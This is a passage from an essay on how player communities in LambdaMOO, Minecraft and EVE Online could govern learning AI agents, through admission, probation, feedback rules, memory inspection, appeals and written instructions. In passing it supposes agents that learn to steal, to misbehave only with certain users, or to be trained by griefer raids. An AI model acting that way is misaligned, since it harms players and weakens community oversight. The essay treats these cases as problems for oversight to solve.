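Deletion also had little lasting effect. Within days the same person returned on a new account as Dr. Jest, who was less aggressive but sometimes stuffed other players into a jar. Deleting a misbehaving agent's character might achieve even less, because the developer could reconnect the same model with the same notes under another name.

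### Ballots, arbitrators and the wizards' return

After the Bungle case, Curtis gave the players a way to make binding decisions. Jennifer Mnookin describes the system in a chapter of Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (2001). Anyone whose character was at least 30 days old could start a petition. Once it had ten signatures, a wizard checked that it was clear and technically feasible, but was not supposed to judge whether it was a good idea. The wizard also wrote down how the change would work, so people knew what they were voting for. With enough further signatures, the petition went to a two-week ballot, where it needed two votes in favour for every one against.

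By February 1996 the players had passed 44 ballots. One let experienced players eject a troublesome guest for an hour, and another let people ban those they disliked from their own rooms. A proposal to make permanent expulsion the recommended punishment for virtual rape failed because it won 59% of the vote, 541 to 379, and needed two-thirds.

The players also set up an arbitration system. Volunteers who had belonged to LambdaMOO for at least four months heard disputes and could impose almost any penalty, including deletion. The other arbitrators could overturn a decision. Decisions bound only the two parties and set no precedent, so an agent that learned from them might have seen similar acts bring quite different penalties.

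One case involved a player called lucifuge2, who kept using commands that moved other characters against their will to places such as "Hell". He had already been punished several times under other names. This time, for two months, he lost all his commands except those for basic communication, though he could still file a complaint if someone harassed him. Some residents blamed the programmer who had written the commands and made them public. People could make the same argument about the developer of an agent that robs chests.

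As Mnookin recounts, the system gradually reached a stalemate. One faction wanted firmer laws and a supreme court, while another thought LambdaMOO was a game and wanted less law or none. Neither could win two-thirds of the vote. On 16 May 1996, the wizards announced that they would make social decisions again. They had found they couldn't separate technical decisions from social ones. The same difficulty would arise with a learning agent, because the length of its memory or the cut-off for a troll filter may look like a technical setting but affects whose lessons the agent keeps.

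The players endorsed the wizards' return by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions, though many probably felt they had no choice. Players were tired of LambdaMOO's politics but still wanted it to exist. In a March 1997 ballot on shutting it down, 1,406 people voted against and only 95 in favour.

### How Minecraft servers and EVE Online are governed

LambdaMOO is a single case, but Frey and Sumner (2019) compared 5,216 amateur Minecraft servers in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*. The administrator who sets up a server makes all the decisions by default and bears the costs. Administrators create rules mainly by installing plugins, small programs that change what players can do. For example, Lockette gives players private storage that others can't steal from, and LogBlock keeps a public history of the things in the world.

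Frey and Sumner measured success by the number of players who returned at least once a week for four weeks in a row. Most servers failed by this measure. The median server had one such player and lasted eight weeks. The larger servers that succeeded had more rules, which covered a wider range of problems. They relied more on rules that increased the administrator's power, managed bad behaviour or protected limited resources such as computer memory.

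The researchers suggest that communities develop complex institutions because larger groups have more problems to solve at once. The comparison fits this idea, but it doesn't show that installing more plugins makes a server succeed, because administrators chose their own plugins, and those whose servers had many loyal players had more reason to install them.

University of Colorado Boulder's *Introducing Modpol* (2022) summarizes Frey's research as showing that autocracy is the norm on Minecraft servers. It raises the question of whether giving players different tools would change this, and presents Modpol, an unfinished program that lets players of a similar game govern themselves. If the software gives controls only to the administrator, an agent on the server will probably answer only to the administrator.

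EVE Online's players have more influence because they elect a council that represents them to the operator, CCP. The council had a say in both the 2014 statement on harassment and the later policy on threats, but CCP still decides whom to ban. A council like this could advise a developer on which scams players accept, but it might know little about the customs of a particular player corporation.

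### Seven ways to influence an agent

Communities already have rules for simpler bots. Wikipedia's volunteers approve bots before letting them edit freely, usually after a trial, and Second Life lets owners register automated characters as scripted agents. A community could go further with an agent that learns. The table lists seven measures it could take, the kind of learning each mainly affects, and the evidence for each.

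| Lever | Learning it mainly affects | Tests on learning programs | Experience with people or simpler bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and labelling | All kinds | Only indirect, from chatbot launches | Wikipedia, Second Life |
| Probation | Learning from rewards; notes | None described here | LambdaMOO's restricted characters |
| Choosing who may reward or correct | Learning from rewards | Cobot; filters for chatbot users | LambdaMOO's waiting periods |
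| Weighting votes | Learning from rewards; written rules | Cobot used equal votes but did not compare alternatives | LambdaMOO's ballots |
| Choosing training records | Imitation; inferring values | Filters for chatbot conversations | Consent and privacy rules |
| Inspecting and erasing memory | In-context adaptation | Experiments that restarted agents without old notes | Public logs on Minecraft servers |
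| Appeal | Any learning from sanctions | None described here | LambdaMOO's arbitrators, Xbox |

Which servers admit an agent determines whom it can learn from. Before admitting one, a server could require the agent's developer to name someone responsible for its conduct and to say whether players' words will be used for training. The people whose private messages were used to train the chatbot Lee Luda never had this information. With a label on the character, players would know they were talking to a program. The label might attract trolls, but it would also let developers separate the agent's lines from human ones in the logs, which helped in LIGHT.

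The server could also limit the number of agents. On a server of 100, twenty copies of one agent sharing a notebook could change a custom much as the stubborn clan did in the earlier example.

Probation limits the damage an agent can do while it learns from rewards or builds up its notes. Like lucifuge2, a new agent could be allowed to talk but not to use commands that affect other people's characters or property. But an agent can't practise leaving other people's chests alone if it has no way to open them, so moderators would have to give it some test chests, then restore its access gradually. They would also need to keep checking the agent after probation, because chatbots trained on simulated users learned to behave badly only with certain people.

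Choosing who may reward or correct the agent matters most for reinforcement learning. LambdaMOO's 30-day wait for petitioners suggests a simple defence against raids by new accounts. But new players are often the victims of griefing, and a waiting period would silence them too. A server could let anyone stop the agent immediately but let only established players change its long-term behaviour. LambdaMOO's residents had a similar emergency control over Cobot in the "silence" verb, although anyone could also train Cobot.

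The players allowed to teach the agent don't all need equal influence. Cobot gave everyone present an equal say, but a chest's owner is usually absent when another player rewards an agent for robbing it. The server might therefore give extra weight to feedback from players whose property the agent has touched.

Low turnout can also skew ballots on the agent's rules. Suppose a server has 120 players, and a clan of 30 wants the agent to treat every unlocked chest as fair game, while everyone else opposes this. If everyone votes, the clan loses by 30 to 90. If only 15 of the others vote, it wins by 30 to 15, which meets the two-to-one margin LambdaMOO required. Requiring half the players to take part would prevent this, since the ballot would count only if at least 30 of the others voted.

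Such a rule can also make it impossible to decide anything. The shutdown ballot drew LambdaMOO's largest turnout up to then, 1,569 people, including those who abstained. A year earlier, Mnookin had put the number of registered characters at about 6,000. Requiring half of them to vote would have invalidated even that ballot, so it would be better to base the requirement on the number of recently active players.

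Control over training records affects imitation learning and attempts to infer players' values. Players could exclude their private messages, and moderators could mark a period when the server was under attack. Deleting every record of misconduct would be a mistake, because the protests that follow it are useful too, as they were in Orkin's restaurant. The records should also include the name of the server they came from and its rules. *Institutional similarity drives cultural similarity among online communities* (2022) reports that having similar rules tends to lead Minecraft servers to develop similar cultures. If so, developers could reduce the confusion caused by pooling records by grouping servers that run similar plugins.

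People can inspect and erase only what the agent has stored outside its weights. If everyone could read the agent's notes, mistakes would be easy to find, but thieves could use the notes too. For example, anyone who read the note that lets an agent take iron from Greta's chest while she is away would learn that she is away. One solution is to let players read and correct the notes that mention them, and let moderators read all the notes. The server should keep a record of deletions, or a griefer could erase the agent's notes about past thefts unnoticed.

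An appeal can correct a mistaken punishment, as many have on Xbox. If an agent has already learned from the punishment, someone also has to undo what it learned. Developers who retrain in batches, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3, could wait for appeals to finish before retraining. An agent that learns continuously from every punishment would learn from a mistaken one before the appeal was decided.

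### Putting the rules into words

Players can also write down how they want an agent to behave. If the agent reads these instructions while it plays, they affect how it adapts in context, and if developers train on them, they can change its weights. Anthropic's experiments with documents about Claude's constitution suggest that such training can work. But a company wrote that constitution and the tests took place outside online worlds, so the results are only weak evidence of how well players would write such instructions.

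LambdaMOO's players voted to add a paragraph to their world's guide to manners, stating that the community did not tolerate sexual harassment and that it might lead to expulsion. Afterwards they argued furiously over whether the guide was advice or enforceable law. A language model reading the guide would also have had difficulty telling which it was. Instructions for an agent should therefore specify which parts are absolute, which are customs with exceptions, and whom to ask when parts conflict.

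Including reasons would also help, as it did in Anthropic's training examples. "Don't take from a chest that someone else filled, because they may be relying on what is in it" gives an agent some idea of what to do about a sack or a barrel, which a bare ban on opening chests does not.

Before a vote, the developer could run the agent under the proposed instructions in a copy of the world and show players the results. This would extend the LambdaMOO wizards' practice of explaining how they would carry out each petition. Players who supported an agent that "protects newcomers" might change their minds after seeing it attack a veteran who was teaching a beginner to fight.

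The community would still need to follow its own written rules. If players approve a rule against stealing but steal every evening, an agent that observes them may reasonably conclude that the rule is no longer in force. Sarkar's agent similarly learned to disregard a chieftain whom the villagers ignored.

### Governing the unlocked chest

The simplest way to protect diamonds in a chest is to install Lockette, a Minecraft plugin that locks chests. An agent then cannot take the diamonds, but it learns nothing about ownership and may steal from chests on a server without locks.

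Another possibility is a visible sign that players agree to respect. Long recounts a similar practice among whalers, drawn from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's work. In the Greenland fishery, a whale belonged to a crew as long as a line connected it to their boat. This suited the slow, fairly docile whales there. Sperm whales were faster and more dangerous, so crews that hunted them accepted that the first to harpoon a whale had the right to it, even without a line. Only the first norm allowed another crew to take a harpooned whale that had broken free, but under both, other crews could see what the claim depended on.

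A Minecraft community could decide that a green sign on a chest means "help yourself" and that every other chest is private. A new agent would get this rule with its instructions. During probation, it would be able to open only its own chests, those with green signs, and some test chests. The test chests would contain useful things but have no green sign, so moderators could see whether the agent left them alone.

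Suppose the agent later takes diamonds from a private chest while the owner is asleep. The next morning, a moderator can use LogBlock's history to find out who took them and attach the owner's complaint to the theft itself. With Cobot, the punishment would have counted against the agent's most recent action instead. The agent's operator might appeal, arguing that the green sign had been there until a prankster removed it. If the moderator confirms this in the log, they cancel the punishment and keep the case out of the training data.

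Tracing thefts also makes the rules easier to infer. The next table revisits the earlier choice between an ownership rule and a rule that only forbids emptying the chest. It compares the original server, where players punish 30% of breaches, with one where the log helps them punish 80%. The other assumptions are unchanged.

| What the agent sees | Belief in ownership, 30% of breaches punished | Belief in ownership, 80% punished |
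|---|---|---|
| One punishment for taking a few diamonds | 86% | 94% |
| Three cases of taking a few diamonds, all unpunished | 29% | Under 1% |

Reliable enforcement makes a bigger difference when people are allowed to take a few diamonds. If players usually catch thieves, three cases of someone taking diamonds without being punished are strong evidence that nobody minds. An agent that knows how reliable enforcement is can then take diamonds from a shared chest with some confidence.

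### Majorities, griefers, tired volunteers and owners

Giving a community control over an agent can make the agent worse. A majority might teach it to ignore players who write in another language, or to enforce a guild's dislike of beginners. Requiring two-thirds of the vote makes such rules harder to pass, but also makes protections harder to pass. LambdaMOO's ballot on virtual rape failed although most voters supported it, and so did a proposed bill of rights. It would be safer for the developer and operator to set some limits before the agent arrives, such as a ban on harassing people, and let players vote only within those limits. Excluded players should also be able to appeal to somebody outside the majority.

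Organised griefers may try to win the votes. Waiting periods and turnout rules make this harder, but a patient clan can keep thirty accounts in good standing for months. Mr. Bungle's quick return shows that banning one account achieves little when registration is easy. A community can reduce the damage by making new rules temporary at first and keeping a copy of the agent's notes from before the vote. It can't rely on these measures if developers have already trained the agent's weights on the clan's rule, so developers should wait until a new rule has lasted for some time before training on it.

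Even honest self-government takes a lot of work. LambdaMOO's wizards withdrew because disputes had exhausted them, and some of the volunteers who replaced them became frustrated too. One arbitrator resigned because the crowd's opinions seemed to count for more than the judgment of the only person who had heard both sides. Many communities wouldn't last long enough to set up such a system. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* (2022) started with 370,000 Minecraft servers and discarded about 70,000 because they had not survived a month.

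Small servers would therefore do better with a few cautious defaults than with ballots and courts. The agent could leave other people's property alone unless invited, keep short notes about players that those players can delete, and stop when anyone tells it to. Larger communities could divide the work among many players, as the Tribunal did. They could also save arbitration for serious or disputed cases. Another AI system might sort the complaints, but players would still have to check whether it understood their norms.

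The most serious objection is that the operator can overrule everyone. LambdaMOO's wizards took back power with an announcement, and a Minecraft administrator can remove a voting plugin as easily as install it. Players still have some bargaining power, because administrators compete for regular players, who can easily move to another Minecraft server. LambdaMOO's wizards also promised to shut the world down if a simple majority voted for it. An operator could similarly promise to remove an agent if players voted for it, and players would at least know if the operator broke that promise.

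The agent's developer may be a different company from the server's operator, which makes control harder still. An administrator can ban the agent and delete any notes on the server, but can't remove the developer's copies or anything that training has put into the weights. A community that wants a say over those needs an agreement with the developer before the agent arrives. Players who dislike the arrangement can leave, but the developer may still have the logs of everything they taught the agent.
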